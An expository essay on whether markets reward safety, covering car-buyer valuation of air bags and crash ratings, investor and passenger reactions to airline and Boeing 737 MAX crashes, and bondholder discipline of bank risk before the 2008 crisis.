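These estimates have several weaknesses. A model's death rate depends partly on who drives it, so a sports car popular with young men will look dangerous even if it is well built. Safer cars also tend to be better in other ways that researchers cannot fully measure, and buyers may be paying for those. The method also assumes buyers knew the risks. Few buyers in the 1970s could have known a model's death rate, so they may have been paying for size or a good reputation, which were associated with safety.

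*New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) avoids some of these problems by comparing used cars of the same model from just before and just after air bags became standard. Each model made that change in the 1990s, often because of federal deadlines, and the cars were otherwise much alike. In 1991 a driver's air bag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year as air bags became common, and by the early 2000s it was negative.

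Rohlfs and colleagues attribute the fall in price to a change in which buyers set it. When few cars had air bags, sellers needed only the buyers who valued them most. As supply grew, sellers also had to attract buyers who valued them less. The falling price therefore shows how much different people valued air bags. It implies a value of $6.6 million to $13 million per life for the median buyer, but between minus $9.6 million and plus $2.9 million for the buyer at the 25th percentile. Many people apparently wanted to avoid air bags, probably because they distrusted them. Newspapers had reported in 1996 and 1997 that inflating bags were killing young children and short drivers.

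Together, the studies are good evidence that many buyers will pay a substantial amount for safety, but the studies can estimate that amount only for features already on sale.

### How air bags became standard

Ford tried again in 1986, offering a driver's air bag on the Tempo and Topaz for about $815. By February 1987 it had sold 749, though Mercedes-Benz had no trouble selling air bags to its wealthier customers. Three years later more than 2.3 million new cars, 27% of the total, had a driver's air bag, and by the 1994 model year 91% of car models did.

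Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered air bags because consumers were willing to pay for them, and that this willingness grew as news of actual crashes spread through the media and friends. In the most famous crash, in Virginia in March 1990, two Chryslers with air bags collided head-on and both drivers walked away. Mannering and Winston conclude that the market worked efficiently, and they doubt the value of safety regulation.

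Albaum replies that they overlook how air bags came to be on sale. In 1984 the government ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, either air bags or belts that closed by themselves. He argues that the companies that made air bags would have given up in the early 1980s without this rule and earlier official support. Albaum was an insurance executive and sat on the board of an institute that campaigned for air bags, and he does not claim to be neutral. But Rohlfs and colleagues note evidence that supports him on this point: Chrysler said that regulation was the main reason it decided to fit air bags throughout its range.

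The two accounts are compatible. The 1984 rule required carmakers to install air bags or another automatic restraint, and buyers then chose air bags over automatic belts, which were cheaper. Congress did not require air bags specifically until 1991, and most carmakers installed them before the law's deadlines later in the decade. European buyers began to demand air bags at about the same time, without any rule, after their car magazines had reported on the American experience. Regulation seems to have produced the evidence that GM's customers lacked in 1975, and demand then led carmakers to install many of the air bags that followed.

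Studies disagree on whether the buyers ended up safer. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire air bags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster, an example of offsetting behaviour, in which people take more risks because they are better protected. Federal researchers estimated in 2001 that air bags alone cut drivers' deaths by 14%. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that estimates based on accident reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, and so cannot detect a change in how people drive. That criticism is fair, but the 2006 study's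 failure to find a significant effect does not show that the effect is zero.

### Crash tests and stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began its New Car Assessment Program in 1979. In the program's test, the agency crashes a car head-on into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour, with belted dummies that record the forces on the head, chest and legs. The law at the time set minimum requirements for a crash at 30 miles per hour. The program's test involves about 36% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed, so cars that all meet the legal minimum can still get very different results.

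At first NHTSA published the readings from its crash-test dummies, which few buyers could interpret. From the 1994 model year it converted them into stars. In the original frontal test, five stars meant a chance of serious injury of 10% or less, and one star meant 46% or more. NHTSA later added ratings for side impacts and rollovers. Since 2007 carmakers have had to print the stars on the price sticker of each new car.

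The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its first test ran 40% of the car's front into a crushable barrier at 40 miles per hour, to imitate two cars colliding head-on, slightly off centre. In 2012 it added a harsher test in which only a quarter of the front hits a rigid barrier, as when a car clips a tree. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, has published star ratings since 1997.

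The scores are somewhat related to deaths in real crashes. In a 1994 study of head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, Charles Kahane of NHTSA found that the driver of a car with a good score was 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of one with a poor score. Comparing two drivers in the same collision accounts for differences in crash severity, but not for the possibility that people may drive a highly rated car less carefully.

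### Buyers and makers

The clearest case of buyers rejecting a car over a low rating is the Rover 100, a small British car whose design dated from 1980. Euro NCAP gave it one star in early 1997. Sales fell sharply, and Rover ended production within about a year. But the car was already near the end of its life, and the bad publicity may only have sped up a decision Rover would soon have made.

IIHS rated the Ford F-150 pickup poor in 2001, after the test crushed the driver's compartment. Ford's pickups remained the best-selling vehicles in the United States, with no visible loss of sales after the rating. The redesigned F-150 of 2004 earned a good rating. The poor rating may have influenced Ford, but the truck was due for a redesign anyway, so some of the improvement might have come without the test.

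Carmakers may respond more than buyers do because they can anticipate the ratings. A company designs a car years before selling it, and cannot know how many customers a poor rating would lose it or whether a rival will advertise a better one. If fixing the structure during a redesign costs little, doing so makes sense even if only a few buyers read the results. The effect on sales is also hard to measure, because once every maker has fixed its cars, buyers have no bad ratings to react to. By 2005 so many models had four or five stars in the American frontal test that Congress's Government Accountability Office warned that buyers could hardly tell them apart.

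Some makers improved only what the test measured. The narrow IIHS test of 2012 struck the driver's side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Buyers who cared about safety presumably wanted their passengers protected too, but they could not see the difference, and nobody had published it until then. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the following year. It found a similar gap in 2022, when it added a rear-seat dummy to its older frontal test and only two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating.

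The safety that star ratings produced counts as market-driven, because carmakers compete for customers and no law requires five stars. But the market had help from a government agency, NHTSA, which was the first to supply the information. Markets tend to undersupply information of this kind. Crashing a new car is expensive, and anyone can repeat a published result for free, so a company that sold test results would struggle to recover its costs. Insurers are an exception because they gain from fewer injuries whoever reads the ratings, though they began their ratings 16 years after NHTSA and used a model it had established. The record of the star ratings supports competition combined with public testing. The period from 1949 to 1976 is a better guide to what buyers did without public testing. Demand for safety existed then, but it was patchy and easily discouraged.

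### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking, in which sensors detect an obstacle and the car brakes by itself, is a recent case where a voluntary promise can be compared with a rule. In March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers, with more than 99% of the American market, had agreed to make it standard on nearly all their cars by September 2022. NHTSA said this would be three years faster than writing a regulation. IIHS reported at the end of 2023 that all 20 had kept the promise for cars and light trucks. In April 2024, after Congress had told it to, NHTSA issued a rule that requires much more than the carmakers had promised.

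| | 2016 commitment | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | September 2022 for most vehicles | September 2029 for most makers |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Brake for them by day and in the dark |
| If a maker fails | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

The carmakers' promise put a basic system in almost every new car years before a rule could have. But most of them could already do what they had agreed to. The requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark matters because about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen at night. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2022 that existing systems reduced collisions with pedestrians by 27% overall, but made no difference on unlit roads in the dark.

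NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' main trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn it, arguing that available technology cannot meet the no-contact requirement. No car sold in 2026 has to comply, so automatic braking in the United States still depends on the voluntary commitment and on ratings. Maheshri and Winston accept that even simple automated safety features can reduce accidents and deaths, but they warn against requiring them too early based on inflated estimates. The voluntary period has given researchers several years of experience with the weaker systems, but none with systems that meet the new standard.

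### People outside the car

A buyer who wants more protection can also buy a heavier car, but part of that protection comes from shifting risk to people in other vehicles. Suppose a 3,000-pound car and a 5,000-pound SUV collide head-on, each at 35 miles per hour, and lock together. The wreck moves at about 9 miles per hour in the direction the SUV was going. The SUV's velocity changes by 26 miles per hour and the car's by 44. If the vehicles weighed the same, each one's velocity would change by 35.

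In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that, for people in a car of a given weight, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40% to 50%. Michelle White, in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), calculated that for each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others occur. Her estimate depends on separating the vehicle's effect from the driver's, which is difficult, but its direction agrees with the physics.

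The American frontal ratings do not capture this harm. The test crashes each vehicle into a rigid wall, which resembles hitting a vehicle of the same weight, so NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal stars only between vehicles within about 250 pounds of each other. A large pickup and a small car can both have five stars, even though the car's occupants would be in far more danger if the two collided. The hedonic estimates have a related flaw. If heavier cars have fewer deaths inside them and sell for more, the method counts the higher price as a payment for safety, although some of the risk has only shifted to other people.

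Pedestrian deaths on American roads rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. IIHS researchers reported in 2023 that vehicles with a bonnet more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they struck than cars with a low, sloping front. But larger vehicles explain only part of the increase. Justin Tyndall, in *Pedestrian Deaths and Large Vehicles* (2021), estimated that about 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2019 if the additional SUVs Americans bought had been cars.

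Crash-test ratings can cover people outside the car if testers include them. Euro NCAP has tested how badly a car's front injures pedestrians since 1997, but for twelve years it published the result as a separate score. Many cars with five stars for protecting occupants had only one or two out of four for pedestrians, and makers had little reason to improve a score that buyers ignored. In 2009 Euro NCAP merged the scores into a single rating, so a car that did badly on pedestrian protection could no longer get five stars, and makers began to design for it. European law had also required some pedestrian protection since 2005, so the rating was not the only cause.

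In the United States, IIHS has rated automatic braking for pedestrians since 2019 and requires a minimum rating for its main awards. In 2024, NHTSA decided to test how cars' fronts injure pedestrians, planning to start with 2026 models. It chose to report the results as pass or fail, separately from its star ratings, much as Euro NCAP had done before 2009.

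## How passengers and investors react to air crashes

Air travellers have no equivalent of the star ratings for cars. They can compare fares and departure times in minutes, but fatal crashes are so rare that even specialists cannot reliably rank the large airlines by safety. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, thinks passengers can probably recognise and avoid a "notorious" airline, but can judge little else about safety. Airlines therefore find it as hard to charge for extra care as carmakers do to charge for a safety feature that buyers cannot see.

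In other ways aviation is well suited to market pressure, because crashes are public and easy to trace to an airline, and most of the people killed are usually its customers. Researchers have therefore studied bookings and share prices after crashes to see whether airlines and aircraft makers suffer financially for their failures.

### What a fall in the share price measures

An event study measures how far a share price moves, beyond the general market, around a piece of news. The researcher first uses an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

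normal return = *a* + *b* × (market return)

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, so the airline's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the first trading day after a crash, the market falls 0.5% and the shares fall 2.1%. The normal return would have been −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −1.5%. If the airline was worth $2 billion, investors seem to think the crash will cost it about $30 million.

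Share prices also move for no obvious reason. If a typical daily movement is 2%, a fall of 1.5% after one crash could easily be chance. But an average over 62 crashes has a standard error of only about 0.25%, so an average fall of 1.5% would be unlikely to be chance.

The result is a single figure for everything investors expect to happen, including passengers going elsewhere, higher insurance premiums, damages beyond the airline's insurance cover, and the cost of new rules or a grounding. Only the first of these is pressure from customers. The figure leaves out what insurers pay, which usually includes most of the aircraft's value and most of the compensation to families. It also reflects early guesses about the cause, because investigators often take a year or more to establish it.

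### Airlines after a crash

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied how investors and passengers reacted to 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. The loss averaged about $12 million in 1990 dollars. These figures come from *Fear of Flying?*, Rose's (1991) review of the research.

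Borenstein and Zimmerman compared each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic it would have had without one, as predicted by a statistical model of demand for that airline. Between 1960 and 1977, when the government controlled fares and routes, crashes had virtually no effect on traffic. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost traffic equal to 10% to 15% of one month's volume, mostly within two months. Passengers may have reacted more because deregulation gave them more airlines to choose from, but the estimate is barely statistically significant and based on only 13 accidents.

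The results for traffic and share value are also hard to reconcile. The lost traffic implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, about eight times the fall in share value. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give lower figures for the same study, a $40 million loss of revenue and a $4.5 million fall in share value, perhaps in the prices of a different year, but the ratio is similar. Rose doubts that lower costs can explain the gap, because an airline saves little by flying emptier planes.

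Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that the fall in share value was quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. Atkinson and Halvorsen estimated from car prices that the value of a statistical life was about $4 million in 1990 dollars. At that value, a crash that killed 50 people would cost $200 million in lives alone. If better maintenance cut an airline's chance of such a crash from 1 in 50 a year to 1 in 100, it would be worth roughly $2 million a year to passengers but would protect only about $120,000 a year of share value. Airlines have other reasons to take care, including safety rules and pilots' concern for their own lives.

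In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found a larger penalty when they separated crashes by fault. After 34 crashes that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell 2.3% over two days, or about $31 million in 1990 dollars. After 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, the estimated fall was about half as large and very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney inferred that investors punish only airlines that are to blame. Rose points out that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

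They also estimated that higher insurance premiums after an at-fault crash cost the airline about $10 million, which accounts for a third to a half of the fall. The rest may reflect lost customers, but it may also reflect expected regulation. Moses and Savage argue that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. If so, being careful does little to lower an airline's premiums, even if a crash raises them.

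Borenstein and Zimmerman found hardly any sign that rivals gain from passengers switching airlines after a crash. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) suggests why. It measured how far each rival's routes overlapped with those of the airline that had the crash, and found evidence that closer competitors gained passengers from that airline. But it also found a loss across other airlines, consistent with some people flying less. Because the two effects are opposite, an average over all rivals can hide both.

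Savage cites similar evidence from Taiwan, where an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash, and its rivals temporarily lost 5%. Small airlines may suffer most from this general fear. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers crashes from 1984 to 1997, reports that small airlines lost traffic after a large airline crashed, and that passengers did not switch to other large airlines.

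These modest reactions do not prove that reputation is a weak incentive. One crash may be bad luck, and passengers who already expect an occasional accident have no reason to think worse of the airline. Rose notes that the reaction would be small if passengers ignored safety, but also if airlines never dared to skimp on it for fear of severe punishment. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share movements after accidents, but they attribute these movements to short-term trading and doubt that they give airlines a direct motive to improve.

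### The DC-10

Aircraft makers should face stronger pressure than airlines do, because their customers are experts. The best-studied early case is the DC-10, made by McDonnell Douglas. On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the fleet.

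Andrew Chalk took this as evidence that market forces can compel manufacturers to invest in safety. Rose is not convinced, because investors may have been reacting to the FAA, which could have ordered an expensive redesign as well as stopping sales. Part of the loss also reversed once evidence pointed to bad maintenance by the airline. Chalk estimated the net loss through various dates in July at 14% to 22%, but when Gordon Karels tried to reproduce the result, his estimates ranged from a 21% loss to a 1% gain.

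Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso compared the DC-10's share of passenger traffic on 18 routes in the six months before the Chicago crash and the six months after, and found no systematic change. They had no data on fares, so they could not rule out that airlines kept their passengers by offering discounts.

Barnett and other colleagues had better data after another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989. In the first two weeks, about a third of travel-agent customers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it, and airlines did not seem to cut fares in response. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level. McDonnell Douglas's shares did no worse than the market, even though early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system. The FAA did not ground the aircraft this time, which supports Rose's suspicion about 1979, although half of the 1979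 loss came before the grounding.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, grew from two aircraft in October 1993 to more than 50 by 1996. On 11 May 1996, one of them caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators unsafely, and they ignited in the hold. Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* reported that ValuJet's market value fell 27% in a week. The FAA grounded the airline in June after an intensive inspection.

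Nethercutt and Pruitt (1997), in *Touched by tragedy*, found that after the ValuJet crash the airline's shareholders suffered immense losses, other low-fare airlines' shareholders suffered large ones, and major airlines' shareholders gained. This is much stronger evidence of a market penalty than the average crash provides, but the penalty did not depend on safety records. Rivals' share prices moved according to the age of their fleets and whether they charged low fares. A low-fare airline with an excellent safety record could therefore lose market value because it resembled ValuJet.

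Low-fare airlines told Jennings, of the magazine *Airline Business*, that they had lost many passengers in the two months after the crash. Reno Air began announcing during flights that it had the newest fleet in the country. But an executive at one low-fare airline said its largest one-day fall in share price came on the day of the FAA shutdown.

Gattuso (2013), in *Airline Safety*, cites ValuJet to support his claim that "no one makes money by putting passengers in danger". Yet ValuJet was profitable within two months of its first flight, and the FAA grounded it before anyone could see whether customers would have forced it to stop flying. It resumed flights that September. The next year it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took AirTran's name, which made its history easier to forget. Safety regulation also remained in force throughout, as Gattuso acknowledges, so the case does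 not show what passengers would have achieved without it.

### How the 737 MAX won approval

Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. Its engines sat further forward and higher than those of older 737s, and this placement tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

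Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

The FAA had to certify that the design was safe, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing. The agency has used manufacturers' employees in this way for decades because it lacks the staff and the detailed knowledge to check everything itself. Since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees had approved many design details on the FAA's behalf. Under this arrangement, the people who know most about the aircraft check it, but their employer loses money if they cause delay. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the unit's members who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

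During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a crew would counter a fault within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The FAA's own analysis relied heavily on Boeing's test flights, which had not revealed the danger of using one sensor (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025, *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*). The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017.

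### Two crashes and a grounding

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than twenty times. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the system that moves the tail, but left the aircraft in service. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Investors and passengers did not see this analysis, and Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the combined death toll to 346.

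China grounded the MAX after the crash, before the New York stock market next opened. European regulators followed on 12 March, and the FAA, one of the last, on 13 March. Boeing's shares fell about 11% over 11 and 12 March and rose slightly on the day of the FAA's order. An event study cannot separate the crash's effect on the share price from that of the groundings, because investors knew about China's order before they could trade and probably expected others.

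After the second crash, passengers in the United States had only three days to avoid the MAX before it was grounded. In an MIT master's thesis, *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, Zhang (2020) looked for avoidance in booking data from American Airlines and Air Canada. Zhang compared bookings on particular flights, total daily bookings and each flight's share of the total, and found no statistically significant avoidance in any of them. But the study covered only two routes, too few to rule out a modest effect elsewhere.

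The FAA did not allow the MAX to fly again until November 2020. Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that Boeing lost $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, and up to $60 billion more from 1,200 cancelled orders. The second figure is a poor measure of lost trust because many cancellations came in 2020, when the pandemic had left airlines with more aircraft than they could use. Contracts also commonly let a buyer withdraw if delivery is a year late.

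Even the $21 billion that Boeing paid is roughly six times the loss from the 346 deaths, which comes to about $3.5 billion at $10 million per statistical life. The airlines in Borenstein and Zimmerman's sample, by contrast, lost only a small fraction of the social cost of their crashes. Boeing lost so much more mainly because regulators grounded a whole fleet, so it had to compensate airlines for aircraft they could not fly and could not deliver new ones. Travellers also paid more, because Southwest was so short of aircraft that it raised fares on its MAX routes by five times the increase in its operating costs.

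### Why airlines kept buying

Boeing and Airbus together hold about 90% of the market for commercial aircraft. Daniel (2024), in *Boeing's market cap takes a $9 billion hit*, reported that Airbus was already building as many aircraft as it could, so an airline that wanted planes soon sometimes had no choice but Boeing. Changing supplier also means retraining pilots and mechanics and buying new spare parts, which is especially hard for airlines such as Southwest that fly only 737s. In June 2019, the owner of British Airways announced that it intended to buy 200 MAX jets while the model was still grounded.

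On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded more than 170 aircraft. Boeing lost over $9 billion in market value by early afternoon on the next trading day. Analysts at Bank of America still recommended the shares and expected orders to hold up, because the market had only two large suppliers.

*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examines this event and seven others in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal. The table gives the average abnormal returns.

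| | Three trading days | Seven trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Embraer, a Brazilian maker of smaller jets | +2.5% | +3.6% |
| 55 airlines | −0.5% (not significant) | −0.8% (not significant) |

The gains for Airbus and Embraer suggest that investors expected some switching. Airlines whose fleets contained a large share of Boeing aircraft lost about 1.5% over three days, although the average airline had no measurable loss. Boeing's seven-day average counts much of the same decline three times, because three of the events were on consecutive trading days in March. Treating those three as one event reduces Boeing's average loss to about 5.2%. Over the same days, newspapers reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit of MAX production and that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation. The March figures therefore include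 expected penalties as well as expected loss of customers.

By late 2026 demand for the MAX was strong. Catchpole (2026), in *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*, reported 165 new orders in October and no cancellations, Boeing's best October since 1997. According to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026), 150 were for the MAX. Boeing had difficulty building enough aircraft. It had delivered 524 in the first ten months of the year, against 621 for Airbus, and expected to miss its target for the 737.

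The criminal case over the two crashes had ended by then. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for a suspended prosecution. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge then rejected a proposed guilty plea. The department agreed to drop the charge in exchange for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

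Oversight tightened after the crashes and later relaxed a little. In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection of every new MAX. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who certifies designs on the agency's behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. After the Alaska accident the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. It let Boeing resume some of the final inspections in September 2025 and raised the production limit to 42 a month in October. Catchpole reports that Boeing plans to reach 47 a month in early 2027.

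### Whether the market or the regulators punished Boeing

Boeing's losses may show that the market punishes unsafe products heavily. The company was worth $248 billion at its peak in 2019 and about $140 billion in January 2024. The pandemic accounts for part of that decline, but Boeing's value fell 11% in two days in March 2019, before the FAA had acted. Some airlines, including Ethiopian and Cayman Airways, also stopped flying the MAX without an order from their governments.

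The months after the Lion Air crash are the better test, because the aircraft was still flying and anyone who distrusted it could avoid it. Investors pushed Boeing's shares to a record, and Zhang's data from two routes show no sign that passengers were avoiding the MAX. After the second crash, the US airlines that flew the MAX kept flying it until the FAA grounded it. Most of the direct costs came from the grounding. The evidence therefore suggests that regulators caused most of the punishment, but they acted so quickly in March 2019 that nobody can know how many customers would have avoided the aircraft on their own.

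The FAA was also slow to act. It had certified the design and, three months before the second crash, had its own estimate of further crashes, but it did not ground the aircraft until most other countries had. Investors and passengers had less reason to react because they had not seen the estimate.

The prospect of such losses did not prevent the original mistake. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors before the MAX returned to service, and doing so from the start would have cost very little compared with $21 billion. A company that understood the danger would have done it for its shareholders' sake, but Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots could handle a failure of the system.

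## Whether investors restrained bank risk before 2008

Investors ought to find banks easier to judge than aircraft makers. Much of the money that a large bank lends comes from other banks, pension funds and fund managers, who employ analysts to work out whether borrowers will repay. These lenders can push a risky bank to be careful by charging it more or withdrawing their money, a pressure economists call market discipline. *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* (Min, 2015) describes how regulators came to rely on it from the late 1980s, and how badly it worked in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

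### How lenders are meant to restrain a bank

Suppose a bank that has borrowed $100 billion moves into riskier property loans, which raises its chance of failing in any year from 0.5% to 2%. If it fails, its lenders expect to lose 60% of their money unless the government bails them out. To cover their expected losses they must charge extra interest of about

(chance of failure) × (share lost) × (1 − chance of a bailout)

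If nobody expects a bailout, the extra interest rises from 0.3% to 1.2% a year, and the bank pays $900 million a year more once it has renewed all its debt. If the property loans add only $500 million a year in profit, the managers will do better without them. But if lenders think there is a 90% chance of a bailout, the bank's costs rise by only $90 million a year, and the managers will keep the loans.

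For investors to restrain a bank, they have to notice its risk and charge more to lend to it, and its managers have to respond to the higher cost by taking less risk. Robert Bliss and Mark Flannery called these two steps monitoring and influence. Bond prices can show whether investors monitor a bank, but not whether they influence it, because the bank may pay the higher rate and keep taking the same risks.

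Small depositors have little reason to watch their bank because the federal government has insured deposits since 1934, up to $100,000 per depositor at each bank before the crisis and $250,000 since. Supporters of market discipline therefore looked to uninsured lenders, especially holders of subordinated debt, bonds that a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other lenders. These bondholders lose money before anyone except the shareholders, and they earn the same fixed interest however well the bank's risky investments do, so they should dislike risk about as much as the deposit insurer does.

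Investors can also buy a credit default swap, a kind of insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a fee of 0.1%, insuring $10 million of a bank's debt costs $10,000 a year. Traders quote these fees every day, so regulators hoped to use them as an early warning.

In 2004 the Basel Committee, through which banking regulators agree international standards, made market discipline one of three "pillars" of an accord known as Basel II. The first pillar set minimum levels of capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and the second covered supervision. The third required banks to publish details of their risks so that investors could judge them. This disclosure had little chance to prevent the crisis, because European banks were only beginning to apply Basel II in 2007 and American regulators did not adopt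 it for their largest banks until the end of that year.

### Evidence that bondholders noticed risk

In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, and protected all its lenders. A senior regulator then told Congress that the government would not let any of the eleven largest banks fail. Flannery and Sorescu (1996) tested whether holders of subordinated debt still paid attention to risk. *Market Discipline in the Secondary Bond Market* (Elyasiani and Keegan, 2017) summarises their results. From 1983 to 1988, yields on the debt had little or no connection with the risks visible in banks' accounts. From 1989 to 1991, after regulators had begun to let these bondholders lose money when banks failed, investors demanded higher yields from banks with worse loans and more debt.

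Donald Morgan and Kevin Stiroh found similar sensitivity to risk among investors in nearly 600 bonds that banks issued between 1993 and 1998. A worse credit rating raised a bank's borrowing cost by about as much as it raised any other company's. Investors were more lenient with the biggest banks, either because they expected the government to rescue them or because those banks were harder to understand.

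Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004), in *A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt*, argued that studies of newly issued bonds can understate investors' sensitivity to risk, because troubled banks may put off selling bonds. They therefore modelled each bank's decision to issue debt as well as the price it paid. They found that investors charged riskier banks more throughout 1985–2002, even in the first three years, when lenders to big banks had the most protection. If so, guarantees weakened investors' response to risk less than Flannery and Sorescu's results suggest. The correction assumes that the confidential ratings supervisors give banks affect whether a bank issues debt but not what investors charge for it.

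Findings like these encouraged proposals to make large banks sell subordinated debt regularly. In some versions, supervisors would act if the yield on this debt was high. In others, a bank that could not sell its debt below a set interest rate would have to shrink. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury reported to Congress on the idea in 2000, but Congress did not adopt it.

There was much less evidence that investors influenced how banks behaved. Bliss and Flannery studied how managers of American banking groups acted after their share and bond prices moved, and found no consistent sign that they responded as investors would have wanted. The proposals to use yields as a trigger for supervisors partly avoided this problem, since investors only had to notice the risk in time.

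### Prices before the crisis

By 2007 a small loss could have ruined any of the large American investment banks. The table shows several firms' leverage, which is their assets as a multiple of their shareholders' money. Min takes these figures from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

| | Leverage reached, 2000–2007 | Fall in assets that would wipe out shareholders |
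|---|---|---|
| Large bank holding companies | 16 to 22 | 4.5% to 6.3% |
| Goldman Sachs | 32 | 3.1% |
| Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers | 40 | 2.5% |

The housing market, to which these firms had lent heavily, was also showing public signs of trouble. Home sales began to drop in 2005 and prices in 2006. More and more borrowers were falling behind on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. Ownit, the eleventh-largest subprime lender, collapsed in December 2006, and New Century, one of the largest, went bankrupt in April 2007. Wall Street firms such as Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Citigroup had financed subprime lenders and bought their loans.

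The price of insuring the banks' debt hardly reacted. At the start of 2007 the yearly fee was roughly 0.1% of the amount insured for Citigroup and 0.2% for Lehman. If traders expected to lose 60% in a default and saw no chance of a bailout, Lehman's fee implied about a 1 in 300 chance of failure each year. Britain's Financial Services Authority later found that the fees for sixteen large American and European financial firms had implied historically low risk. A study of subordinated debt by Kevin Lee and colleagues, covering 2002–2007, found that investors rewarded banks for good performance but did not penalise them for taking more risk.

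Banks weren't wary of one another either. Before August 2007, they charged each other only about 0.1 percentage points more for three-month loans than the expected overnight rate. In October 2008, that gap exceeded 3.5 points.

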